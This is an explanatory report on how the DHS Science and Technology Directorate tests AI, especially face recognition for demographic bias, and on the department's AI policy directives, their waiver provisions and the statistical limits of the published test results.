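# Testing and Rules for AI at the US Department of Homeland Security: The Role of the Science and Technology Directorate

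## What does the Science and Technology Directorate test, and with what means?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the US department responsible for border control, immigration enforcement, airport security and disaster response. Congress created it in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, largely by combining existing agencies. It is the third largest federal agency, with roughly 272,000 civilian and military staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Its components, the agencies and offices that make up the department, do most of its work. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects travelers and goods at the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains and deports people and investigates cross-border crime, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers. The components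 buy and run much of their own technology, including AI.

The DHS Science and Technology Directorate (the Directorate) is the department's research, development and testing arm. Under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, its head advises the Secretary of Homeland Security on research priorities and conducts and coordinates research, testing and evaluation for the whole department. The Directorate does not run checkpoints, and the Under Secretary for Management has the final word on large purchases. The Directorate's influence on what DHS uses therefore depends on how much weight other officials give its findings.

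### What a test can establish

Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and judging whether that is good enough for its intended use. The judgment depends on the requirement as much as on the system. A 2019 report on testing at DHS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example. In December 2016 the department's test director rated one of TSA's passenger screening technologies not effective because it screened too few passengers per hour. TSA's program then rewrote the requirement to count items screened per hour. In September 2018 the director reassessed the test data against the new requirement and confirmed that the technology met it.

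DHS purchasing rules distinguish developmental from operational testing. Contractors usually do developmental testing, in laboratories and other controlled settings, to find design faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, actual users work with the system in the field under realistic conditions, and someone independent of the developer runs the test. Specialists in biometrics, which means recognizing people by face, fingerprint or iris, also run scenario tests, in which volunteers use a complete system in a laboratory set up to resemble the real setting.

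More realistic tests give the tester less control. A laboratory can run a face recognition algorithm over millions of stored photographs, but that leaves out the camera, the lighting and the hurried passenger. A scenario test puts these back, and because the testers know who each volunteer is, they know when the system has made a mistake. In the field, testers often lack that knowledge. According to slides from a 2011 meeting of the NDIA, a US defense industry association, DHS staff must carry on with their mission during an operational test, may come across real explosives, and have to follow standing procedures even when these do not suit the test. The slides rate such tests as very realistic, but with some loss of control for the tester. Impostors are also rare among travelers, so a month of testing at a real checkpoint may include none, and the test would then not measure how often the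 system lets them through.

AI makes testing harder. GAO recounted that the Coast Guard's Fast Response Cutter, a patrol boat, failed to meet its availability requirement in 2013 because of its main diesel engine, then earned a good rating in 2017 after further testing showed that the program had dealt with the problem. Engineers could open the engine and find the fault. But a tester with a vendor's closed AI product can often only feed in inputs and record the outputs, without access to the model or its training data. The usual fix for a fault is a new version, which may have new faults and so needs its own test.

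A test result also applies only to the kind of data used in the test. An algorithm that does well on passport photographs may do badly on stills from a surveillance camera. Its performance may also decline over time as the people, cameras or forgeries involved change.

The number of trials also limits what a test can show. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. (The bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for the error rate *p*.) If 500 volunteers each try a system once and it never fails, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. For a group of 50 of those volunteers, the bound is about 6 percent, which is too loose to rule out a serious difference between groups. Showing that errors occur less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about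 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can run that many comparisons on stored photographs, but rarely with volunteers in a laboratory.

### The review of major purchases

Much of the Directorate's testing work is checking tests that others run. Its Test and Evaluation Division, part of the Office of Test and Evaluation, does this checking. A contract notice republished by FedOps, a federal contracting website, lists the office's functions as acting as the department's authority on testing, independently reviewing test results, setting testing policy and developing the testing workforce. According to the notice, the office also aims to do everything possible to help programs reduce the risk of an unfavorable outcome, so it helps the same programs whose test results it reviews.

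The process applies to major acquisition programs, which GAO defined as those expected to cost $300 million or more over their lifetime. The program's manager begins with a test and evaluation master plan, which sets out the developmental and operational tests the system will need and must be approved by the director of the Office of Test and Evaluation. In May 2019 DHS moved the deadline for the plan's first version to an earlier milestone, so that test planning would start sooner. The contractor then usually does the developmental testing, overseen by the program manager. For the operational test, which takes place in the field, the program needs an operational test agent. The agent can be another government agency, a contractor or a unit of the component itself, as long as it is independent of the developer. The director approves the choice of agent and, later, the detailed plan for each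 operational test.

After the agent has run the test, the director writes a letter of assessment. It gives an independent judgment of whether the test was adequate and how well the system did on effectiveness (whether it does the job), suitability (whether it is reliable and available enough to be useful) and resilience to cyberattack. The letter goes to the Acquisition Review Board, on which the director also sits, before the department commits to production or deployment. The Under Secretary for Management or a delegate chairs the board, makes the decision and records it, with any conditions, in a memorandum.

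A system that misses one or more of its key requirements can still receive a favorable letter. It can be rated "effective with limitations" if it shows some added usefulness in operation, and GAO counted that rating as favorable. For instance, CBP's Multi-role Enforcement Aircraft was available for use less often than required, but the director rated it suitable with limitations because its availability had improved after the test.

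Between August 2010 and December 2018, the director issued 49 letters with ratings, 29 favorable and 20 unfavorable. Only 10 of the 22 letters on TSA's screening equipment were favorable, compared with 19 of the other 27. According to GAO, an important reason was that vendors submitted immature technology, which failed repeatedly and needed several retests. The overall share of favorable letters rose from 10 of 25 in fiscal years 2012–2015 to 15 of 18 from 2016 on. About half of those 15 went to programs that had previously failed, which suggests that at least some of them used the bad results to fix problems.

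The DHS leadership rarely refused programs outright. GAO examined 38 decision memorandums that followed these tests and found that in 26 of them the leadership attached conditions to its approval or ordered the program to fix problems. In March 2011, for example, TSA wanted to buy an explosives detection system that had been used too little during its test to support a rating. The leadership let TSA buy only 28 units until it had retested the system, which it did by September. In one case GAO described, an unfavorable letter helped stop a logistics system at the Federal Emergency Management Agency from proceeding as planned. DHS paused the program in 2014 and let development resume two years later.

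The process covers large programs with a budget, a manager and a series of milestones, so it does not reach every use of AI. If a component licenses an AI product for a few million dollars, or turns on an AI feature in software it already owns, the spending is well below the $300 million threshold unless the product belongs to a larger program. The testing requirements for such uses come mainly from the department's AI policies, Policy Statement 139-06 and the later Directive 139-08.

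Even a large program can put a system into service before its review is complete. CBP's Biometric Entry-Exit Program, which uses face recognition to confirm travelers' identities, started in June 2017 and had equipment working in airports by December 2018. Its review for full deployment was not due until September 2019, and officials told GAO that they would test its resistance to cyberattack only after that, because they needed time to develop a more rigorous test plan. By the end of 2018, only five programs of any kind had gone through cyber testing that led to a rating, and three of them failed.

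The Division now conducts few reviews. In fiscal 2025 it approved two letters of assessment and one test master plan, whereas the 49 letters that GAO studied average nearly six a year. The count does not show whether any of the three documents concerned AI, but it makes it unlikely that most of the department's AI is scrutinized through this process.

### The Maryland Test Facility and the AI testbed

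The Directorate does its own hands-on testing of AI mainly at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory outside Washington for biometric systems. Staff build a mock-up of a setting such as an airport checkpoint or boarding gate and have paid volunteers walk through it. They can record whether the camera took a usable picture, how long each person needed and whether the system identified that person correctly. They also know the volunteers' age, sex and skin tone, so they can compare results between groups. These comparisons are the basis of the department's work on bias in face recognition.

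The Directorate is well equipped to test face recognition. It has the building, the volunteers and years of practice, and it does not have to rely on vendors' claims. But its method suits systems that people stand in front of. It is of little use for testing a language model that summarizes case files or software that ranks shipments for inspection. For those, a tester would need realistic records, correct answers to compare against and staff who know the work.

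In its 2024 AI roadmap, the department promised that the Directorate would create a federated AI testbed, a set of linked test resources rather than a single laboratory, to give components independent assessments of their AI systems. A component without its own testers could then have turned to someone other than the vendor. It is unclear whether DHS built the testbed and, if so, what it has tested. The budget gives no sign of a large investment. The Congressional Research Service cited new and larger projects in cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience to explain the increase in research money that the administration requested for the Directorate for fiscal 2027, and did not mention AI testing.

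### Staff and money

The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the Directorate's positions from 573 to 408, or 29 percent, while keeping its funding roughly steady. Total funding would be $753.7 million, up from $741.6 million in 2025 but $5 million less than the administration requested for 2026. The Congressional Research Service attributed the main reductions to the closure of the Plum Island facility, an animal disease laboratory off Long Island.

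Congress has given the Directorate more to do. The fiscal 2026 appropriations act, which became law on April 30, 2026, dismantled the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction and moved part of its research to the Directorate, along with $54 million to pay for it. That money is for work such as detecting nuclear material and has no evident connection with AI.

Only small sums in the Directorate's budget are labeled as AI testing. The 2026 budget request sought $180,000 for one AI specialist in the Directorate's AI testing work, or about one dollar in every 4,200 requested for the Directorate that year. This figure does not include everything the Directorate spends on testing AI, since much of its face recognition work also involves AI. Still, one post is little for a department with so many components using the technology.

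Staffing was the weak point in DHS testing long before AI became a priority. In 2019 GAO found that most major programs lacked a test manager with the highest level of certification, and that the test office's own data on those managers were wrong for about half of the programs. Officials said that DHS had authorized no changes to the office's federal workforce since 2014, although its duties had grown. They were concentrating on programs already in testing and could not help those at an early stage, which is when advice is easiest to follow. In November 2022 the Division began surveying test staff on whether their courses had prepared them for the job, and GAO has since closed its recommendation on training.

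Contractors fill part of the gap. In 2026 DHS extended a support contract for the Division to avoid an interruption while it prepared a new competition. The contract covers program management, help with testing policy and direct support for the office's director. With more money and fewer employees, the Directorate will probably rely more on such contracts. Contractors can plan tests and analyze data, but the letter of assessment is the director's own judgment, and the director needs staff who understand AI well enough to question what vendors and components submit. The rest of the department may have less of that expertise to lend because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the 2027 request also takes $33 million from the AI Corps, the team of AI specialists at headquarters, and related software development staff.

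## What do the department's AI use policies require?

DHS has had a general policy on AI since August 2023. It applies to AI products at any price, unlike the review of major acquisitions. Directive 139-08 replaced the original policy, Policy Statement 139-06, in January 2025, and Revision 01 of the directive took effect in September 2026.

### Policy Statement 139-06

The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue policies on how the department buys and uses AI, with full consideration of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the security of AI systems against misuse. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas signed Policy Statement 139-06 on August 8, 2023. DHS (2023) announced it in September, together with Directive 026-11 on face recognition.

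In the statement, DHS committed to the principles of President Trump's December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI, which already required agencies to test their AI regularly against those principles. The trade publication HSToday quoted a further condition, that DHS would use AI "only where AI adoption improves mission effectiveness". Taken literally, this condition requires measurement, because a component cannot know that AI is an improvement without comparing it with how staff did the work before.

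The statement also barred DHS from making decisions with AI based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, age, disability and several other characteristics, and from using AI for improper mass surveillance. Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023) quoted another limit, which barred the department from using AI to target people in reprisal for exercising their constitutional rights.

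DHS's most specific promise about testing was to "test and validate" AI where discrimination was possible, and to use disparate impact analysis where appropriate. This analysis compares outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended to treat them differently. Suppose software selects 300 of 10,000 travelers in one group for extra inspection and 150 of 10,000 in another. Travelers in the first group are twice as likely to be selected. The analyst then asks whether a legitimate need explains the disparity, and whether another method would work as well with a smaller disparity.

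The result can depend on which outcome the analyst compares. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a difference is a warning sign if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. In the example, 97 percent of the first group and 98.5 percent of the second pass without extra inspection, a ratio of about 0.98, so the software meets the four-fifths rule. But if the analyst compares the rates of inspection, the ratio is 0.5. The analyst also needs data on which group each person belongs to. The Maryland Test Facility has this data for its volunteers, but a component may have no reliable record of race for the people in its case files.

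The testing clause did not say who should do the testing, so a component could do it itself, ask the Directorate or rely on the vendor. Components had to analyze disparate impact only "where appropriate", which left them room to decide that the requirement did not apply. The face recognition directive was more specific and made the head of the Directorate responsible for developing performance measures and test procedures.

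The Directorate's head, Under Secretary Dimitri Kusnezov, helped make the department's policy on AI in general. He co-chaired the AI Task Force, which Mayorkas created in April 2023 and which wrote the policy statement. The other co-chair was Eric Hysen, the chief information officer, whom Mayorkas also appointed as the first chief AI officer to oversee the department's use of AI. The two men and the heads of procurement, privacy, civil rights and policy were to set up an AI Policy Working Group. HSToday reported that the group would advise components on the risks of their AI and make recommendations for a lasting policy, and that a formal directive was due within 12 months.

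Besides testing, DHS planned to write a risk management framework for AI and use it to evaluate every use early on, with additional advice for the riskier ones. The civil rights office led a Responsible Use Group, which assessed risks in the Task Force's own projects. Reviews like these can show that a planned use is unlawful or poorly thought out, but they cannot measure how often the system will be wrong.

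### Directive 139-08

DHS issued the formal directive on January 15, 2025, about five months late and five days before President Trump returned to office. Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed it. It applies to all AI in the department, including AI in intelligence work and national security systems, as CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025) noted.

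It has a longer list of prohibited uses than the 2023 statement. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, DHS staff may not:

- rely on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement action, civil enforcement action or the denial of government benefits;
- make or support decisions through unlawful or improper consideration of race, religion, disability and similar characteristics, or of someone's emotional state or predicted behavior;
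- improperly profile, target or discriminate against people on those grounds;
- conduct unlawful or improper mass monitoring, surveillance or tracking;
- share the department's data or AI output with third parties for uses that break the law or government policy;
- use AI in any other way that breaks the law or government policy.

DHS had already prohibited relying on face recognition alone, and it later extended that rule to all AI. The rule covers arrests, searches and fines, where a mistake would hurt people most. But an officer can comply by glancing at the case file and agreeing with the software. To find out whether officers catch its mistakes, someone would have to test the officers and the software together, with some wrong outputs mixed in.

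Most of the other prohibitions depend on the words "unlawful" and "improper". The law already prohibited unlawful uses, so the directive adds most where a use is lawful but improper. Someone in the department has to decide what counts as improper.

The directive's testing terms apply when the department buys AI. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition*, reported that the technical requirements in AI contracts should cover test and evaluation and risk management, settle who owns the data, and support transparency and the evaluation and improvement of the system's performance. A contract is a good place for such terms because a buyer has more leverage over a vendor before signing than after. For example, a component buying a tool to summarize case files could demand the right to test it on files it chooses, set a maximum error rate and require the vendor to submit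 each new version for retesting.

The usefulness of such terms depends on the skill of the people who write them. If a component asks for a test without stating the data, the number of trials or the passing score, the vendor can meet the requirement with a favorable demonstration. The terms also do not cover an AI feature that a vendor adds to software under an older contract, unless that contract already gives the component a right to test.

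The directive also requires components to report incidents involving their AI. These reports can reveal problems that tests miss, such as rare errors or a decline in performance after the system goes into service. However, staff can only report errors they notice. An officer may discover during an inspection that software wrongly flagged a traveler, but probably nobody will find out if it wrongly clears a smuggler. A component may therefore have few incident reports because its AI works well or because it does little to look for errors.

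It is unclear whether the directive gives the Directorate any testing duties of its own. According to Edwards, the chief AI officer leads governance and sets priorities for deploying AI, while the chief information officer sets data standards and ensures that AI meets cybersecurity requirements. Neither role, as described, includes independently testing whether a system works. FedScoop and CDO Magazine did not mention a role for the Directorate either. If the directive gives it no testing duties, a component that wants an outside test has to ask for one.

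DHS had trouble both writing its policies and carrying them out. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, praised it in early 2025 for appointing a chief AI officer and taking stock of its AI, but found 20 areas that needed improvement. The inspector general warned that without proper, continuing oversight, the department's AI was more likely to infringe people's safety and rights, according to the trade news site Biometric Update.

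### Revision 01

The revised directive took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it in October without an announcement. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), it is mostly in line with the 2025 version and keeps the ban on improper mass surveillance with minimal changes. Wilkinson mentions no change to the testing terms or the Directorate's role, so both are probably largely unchanged.

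DHS removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. These changes do not necessarily end testing for bias, because the department still has to compare results between groups to find out whether an AI product discriminates. But the policy now puts less pressure on reluctant components to make that comparison.

The chief privacy officer's duty also changed, from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them. The new wording is weaker, since a system can comply with every rule and still leave people with less privacy than before. The change may have little legal effect, because the Homeland Security Act of 2002 already makes the privacy officer responsible for assuring that technology does not erode privacy protections, and a directive cannot repeal a statute.

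Apart from a new power to waive requirements, the main addition is that DHS must share its custom-developed code, AI models and related data within the department and with other agencies, following an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It must also publish AI code as open-source software. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that this could make the department more transparent. But he worried that one component would adopt a model that another had built and reviewed for a different mission, even though the original privacy and civil rights analysis might not fit the new use.

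A second component that reuses a model saves the cost of building one but still has to pay for a test, because the earlier test results may not carry over to the new use. Publishing code makes it easier for outsiders to find faults, but they often cannot reproduce a model's results without the model and its data. The requirement covers custom-developed code, so it does little to open up the commercial products that are hardest to test.

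Official statements about these rules now often use a different name for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In a DHS statement, the term can therefore refer to any AI, including software that sorts documents, although outside government it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, so it does not alter what the directive covers. The directive still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion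 among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still using the old term. Searches for records of AI testing at DHS now need to include both terms.

### The power to waive requirements

The most disputed change in Revision 01 lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. The officer could, for example, exempt a contract from the testing terms. As written, the power also extends to the rule against making an arrest based on AI output alone.

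"A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told Wilkinson. He objected that the officer can grant a waiver without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public, and that waivers have no expiration date. DHS's 2023 face recognition directive had a narrower exception. It let the chief information officer approve a new use in an emergency, but only provisionally for 30 days and with notice to the privacy and civil rights offices.

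The new power's one stated limit is that a waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, still called the power "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". In her view, any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

The limit does rule out some waivers. The chief AI officer cannot make illegal discrimination legal or excuse DHS from a statute. The budget office also has its own rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency can waive those rules only for a specific system, for reasons such as an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and must report the waiver publicly, according to FedScoop. Bowman's point about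 public notice is therefore weaker for these systems.

But the limit is weakest where the directive goes well beyond other law and policy. It gives little protection against surveillance that is lawful but improper, and little assurance that DHS will test AI it has not classed as high-impact. The directive also applies to national security systems, which the budget office's rules exempt. In these areas, the main safeguard may be the department's own policy, which one official can set aside.

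That official also has reasons to want AI in use. When Mayorkas created the post, he asked its holder to promote both innovation and safety, and every holder so far has also been chief information officer, responsible for much of the department's technology. The power took effect at a time of turnover. In late August the chief information officer, Antoine McCord, was about to leave, according to *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone has used the power yet.

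The directive bans improper large-scale monitoring and the improper use of behavior predictions. In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would enable the agency to monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud before they happen. Monitoring a million people is clearly large-scale, so the ban on monitoring applies if the monitoring is improper.

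ICE told Wilkinson that its use of "Super Intelligence" is subject to rules on governance, documentation and reporting. It said that if the contractor uses such technology, ICE's own information office will assess whether the intended use is consistent with Revision 01. ICE thus accepts that the directive applies to its contracts. But the agency that wants the system would also be assessing it, and the assessment would cover the system's role and purpose rather than its accuracy.

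Accuracy is especially important when a system looks for rare behavior in a large population. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the million people will commit fraud, and that the software flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8 percent of the flags would be right. ICE would need to measure the real rates to know how much suspicion a flag justifies, but its statement did not mention a test.

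## How is face recognition tested for bias, and what did the tests find?

Testers of face recognition usually use "bias" to mean a demographic differential, a difference in performance between groups of people, for example by race, skin tone, sex or age. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) traces evidence of such differences back at least to a government evaluation in 2002. It also describes a study of photographs from a county sheriff's office, in which every program tested had more difficulty recognizing women, Black people and younger people. Those programs predate deep learning, the method behind current products, so DHS cannot assume that its own systems have the same differences or that they have none.

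### Directive 026-11

In September 2023, DHS issued Directive 026-11, which requires the department to test all uses of face recognition and face capture for unintended bias and to retest them periodically. Face capture means detecting a face and taking a usable picture of it. Face recognition then compares the picture either with one claimed identity (one-to-one), as when a checkpoint checks a traveler's face against the photo on an ID card, or with a gallery of many people (one-to-many), as when an investigator searches a photo collection for an unknown suspect.

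The directive also has rules to limit the harm from errors. Outside law enforcement, US citizens can opt out of face recognition. When DHS uses the technology to identify someone, a human examiner must review any possible match, and officers may not take enforcement action on the match alone.

The Directorate decides how to measure a system, but the chief information officer and the head of the component decide whether to approve it, according to HSToday. Under the directive's 30-day emergency approval, the component only has to start its compliance work within that time, so it can use a new system before anyone at DHS has tested it.

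It is unclear whether the directive is still in force. It was on the DHS website on February 14, 2025, and disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. DHS could not tell the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, whether it was still official policy. In a May 2025 report on TSA's face recognition, the staff recommended restoring the directive and publicly affirming it, or issuing a similar one.

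A DHS spokesperson attributed the directive's removal from the department's website to routine maintenance and denied any change in policy, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. But Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS rescinded the directive on or before February 14, 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. There is no public confirmation that DHS rescinded or replaced it. The spokesperson's denial is the best available evidence and suggests that the directive still applies. However, a DHS component could more easily ignore the directive while the department keeps the text off its website.

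The uncertainty matters more for testing than for arrests, because Directive 139-08 separately prohibits law enforcement action based on AI output alone, though that rule can be waived. The duty to test every use of face recognition for bias comes from Directive 026-11, as does the Directorate's role in that testing.

### How a scenario test works

The Directorate tests face recognition mainly through scenario tests at the Maryland Test Facility, using volunteers recruited from the general public. In a May 2019 test, 345 volunteers used nine face capture devices, according to *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021). The volunteers reported their own race when they enrolled. Staff measured their skin tone with a calibrated instrument, because skin color in a photograph also depends on the camera and the lighting.

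Each volunteer also needs a reference picture, which stands in for a passport photo. In the 2019 test, a trained operator used a webcam to photograph the volunteers against a plain gray background, following an international standard. The testers also had pictures of the same people taken one to five years earlier. These make the test more realistic, since faces change and travelers often carry old photos.

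The volunteers then use the system as a traveler would, and the testers count how many of them it manages to photograph:

capture success rate = volunteers with a usable picture ÷ volunteers who tried the system

Failures at this stage are common. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) used data from a test of 11 commercial face capture systems with 333 volunteers. Every system failed to photograph some of the volunteers, and the test produced 3,324 face pictures. If each volunteer tried each system once, about 9 percent of the 3,663 attempts produced no picture.

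Next, matching software compares the pictures and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system accepts the pair as the same person. The testers can then calculate two error rates:

false non-match rate = same-person comparisons that the system rejects ÷ all same-person comparisons

false match rate = different-person comparisons that the system accepts ÷ all different-person comparisons

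Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Readers can learn little about a system's accuracy from a low false non-match rate unless they also know the false match rate at the same threshold. For example, a system that accepted everyone would have a false non-match rate of zero.

Neither error rate counts people the camera failed to photograph. The share of genuine travelers who get through is the capture success rate multiplied by one minus the false non-match rate. If a system captures 93 percent of faces and correctly matches 99 percent of those, about 92 percent of travelers get through.

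Finally, the testers calculate each rate separately for each group and check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. This works fairly well for false non-matches but is harder for false matches. An impostor would probably choose the ID of someone who looks similar, so the most useful comparisons are between people of the same sex, race and rough age. The 345 volunteers of 2019 form 59,340 pairs, but a group of 50 who are alike in these ways forms only 1,225. Even if none of those pairs produced a false match, the true rate could be as high as about 0.24 percent, far above what operators usually want. It could be higher still, because each person appears in 49 pairs and the trials are not independent.

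For this reason, testers mostly measure false match rates by group on large collections of stored photographs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, ran one such study. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* calls it the largest study of demographic differences by number of algorithms and datasets.

False matches matter most in one-to-many searches, because each additional person in the gallery is another chance of a mistake. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery has *N* people, not including the person being searched for, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose *f* is one in a million. With a gallery of 200 people, about as many as on a flight, the chance is 0.02 percent. With a gallery of a million, it is 63 percent. If the false match rate for one group is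 ten times higher, a search of the larger gallery will almost certainly produce a wrong candidate for someone in that group.

The Directorate has also used scenario tests to compare commercial products, at events it calls biometric rallies. In one test, people walked through a checkpoint in groups of two to four, and the best combination of camera and software identified more than 97 percent of them in under two seconds per person, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Testing Shows Effectiveness Of Facial Capture, Recognition With Small Groups*. A DHS component may buy a worse combination, and the public results do not always help it choose, because agreements with vendors can require the Directorate to hide product names. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, for instance, lists its matching programs only as "face1" to "face5".

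### The January 2025 results

On January 17, 2025, DHS published a report on eight uses of face recognition and face capture by TSA, CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of ICE. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*, DHS used direct tests, statistics from systems in operation and third-party tests, and compared groups where possible. The Directorate tested the most significant uses at the Maryland Test Facility, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. The published percentages for TSA and CBP come from tests of this kind. Homeland Security Investigations searches for victims and perpetrators of child sexual abuse with tools such as Clearview AI, which has a large database of social media photographs. A scenario test would not suit such searches, so DHS probably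 relied on other evidence.

TSA's checkpoint system, CAT-2, takes a picture of the traveler and compares it with the photo on their ID. The Directorate tested it in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that both face capture and matching worked more than 99 percent of the time, and that the whole process took 23 seconds on average. Matching succeeded for 98 percent of Black volunteers, the lowest rate of any group. The rate for white volunteers was above 99 percent, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

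Matching failed at least twice as often for Black volunteers as for white ones, though the difference was only about one percentage point. If the same rates hold at airports, about 20 of every 1,000 Black travelers will fail to match, compared with fewer than 10 of every 1,000 white travelers. A failed match is usually a minor inconvenience, because a TSA officer then resolves the problem. The difference would matter more where a failed match leads to questioning or a missed flight.

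The worst result was for a prototype that TSA was trying out for PreCheck, its program for travelers who have passed a background check. The prototype captured only 93 percent of faces. The rate ranged from 88 to 97 percent depending on skin tone, race, gender and age, and was lower for people with darker skin. Once the system had a picture, it matched more than 99 percent of travelers correctly. The problem was the face detection algorithm, which checks that a picture contains a face before passing it on. A test of the matching software on stored photographs would have missed this fault.

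TSA responded by adding a step in which someone takes the picture manually, which adds two to three seconds. It also planned to test and introduce a better detection algorithm later in 2025. The manual step should let more people through, but travelers with darker skin will still need it more often until TSA replaces the algorithm, so the demographic differential remains.

The results for CBP were better. In its Global Entry touchless portals, which serve travelers approved in advance, matching succeeded for 97 percent of people aged 18 to 30 and more than 99 percent of people in other age groups, according to MeriTalk. The 97 percent rate was the lowest for any group in CBP's uses. In tests of CBP's technology, matching succeeded for 98 percent of people with darker skin and more than 99 percent of people with lighter skin.

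DHS cautioned that it had designed this round of tests to detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more, so it could not say whether the smaller differences at CBP were real.

The reason is the number of volunteers. Testers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and want an 80 percent chance (the test's power) of detecting one that does. To distinguish success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ under those conditions, they need about this many people in each group:

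*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)<sup>2</sup>

Detecting a difference between success rates of 99 and 94 percent takes about 210 people per group. It takes about 765 per group for 99 and 97 percent, and about 2,300 for 99 and 98 percent. These figures are illustrative and assume each person tries the system once.

On the same assumptions, even the large CAT-2 test was too small to show whether the system works as well for Black travelers as for white ones. If half of 1,600 volunteers had been Black and half white, the test would have had less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 99 and 98 percent. Nextgov reported that the results did not vary significantly by age, gender, race or skin tone, which is good evidence against a large difference but weak evidence against a small one.

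Chance can also produce apparent differences between groups. If testers compare 20 pairs of groups at the 5 percent level, they should expect to find about one difference even when the system works equally well for every group. But lower success rates for people with darker skin appeared in the tests of CBP's technology and of both TSA systems, and this pattern is consistent with some earlier research, so it is probably not all due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

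A larger gap in the public figures is the lack of false match rates by group. The percentages that Biometric Update, Nextgov and MeriTalk reported are all success rates for genuine travelers. They show how often the systems work for these travelers, but not how often they would let an impostor through or point investigators to the wrong person. A group can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if software scores strangers in one group as unusually similar, members of that group will rarely fail to match their own photos but will often match someone else's.

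Field data could show whether the laboratory results apply at airports. TSA does some limited testing at checkpoints, and the Directorate independently analyzes the data. CAT-2 normally deletes each picture after the match, so TSA has to change the system's settings to keep data for a test. Like data from other field tests, these data would be of little use for measuring false matches.

### How much of the difference comes from the camera

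The PreCheck result is consistent with other evidence that group differences often arise before the matching software runs. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* describes an experiment in which researchers used one commercial matching program to compare pictures from eleven kiosks. People with darker skin took longer to get through and had lower similarity scores against their own photos. The size of the effect differed between kiosks even though the matching program was the same, so the cameras must have caused part of it.

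Exposure is a likely explanation. A camera that adjusts itself to a bright background can leave a dark face with too little detail, and the matching software cannot restore that detail. Better lighting or a different exposure setting might then reduce the difference without changing the AI.

However, the same paper cites an experiment in which darker skin did not appear to be the main cause of lower accuracy for African Americans. Both findings could be true if skin tone matters mostly when the camera handles it badly, and other causes matter more when the pictures are good. Either way, a component cannot rely on a vendor's test of the matching software alone, and it needs to compare groups again when it changes the cameras or the lighting.

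### Remote identity tests

The Directorate pays more attention to impostors in its tests of remote identity checks, in which people prove who they are by sending a selfie and a photo of their ID from a phone. Its first series, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, had three tracks, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally*. One tested whether software could tell if an ID such as a driver's license was valid, another whether it could match a selfie to the photo on the ID, and the third whether it could tell a live person from a spoof, such as a mask or a photo of a photo.

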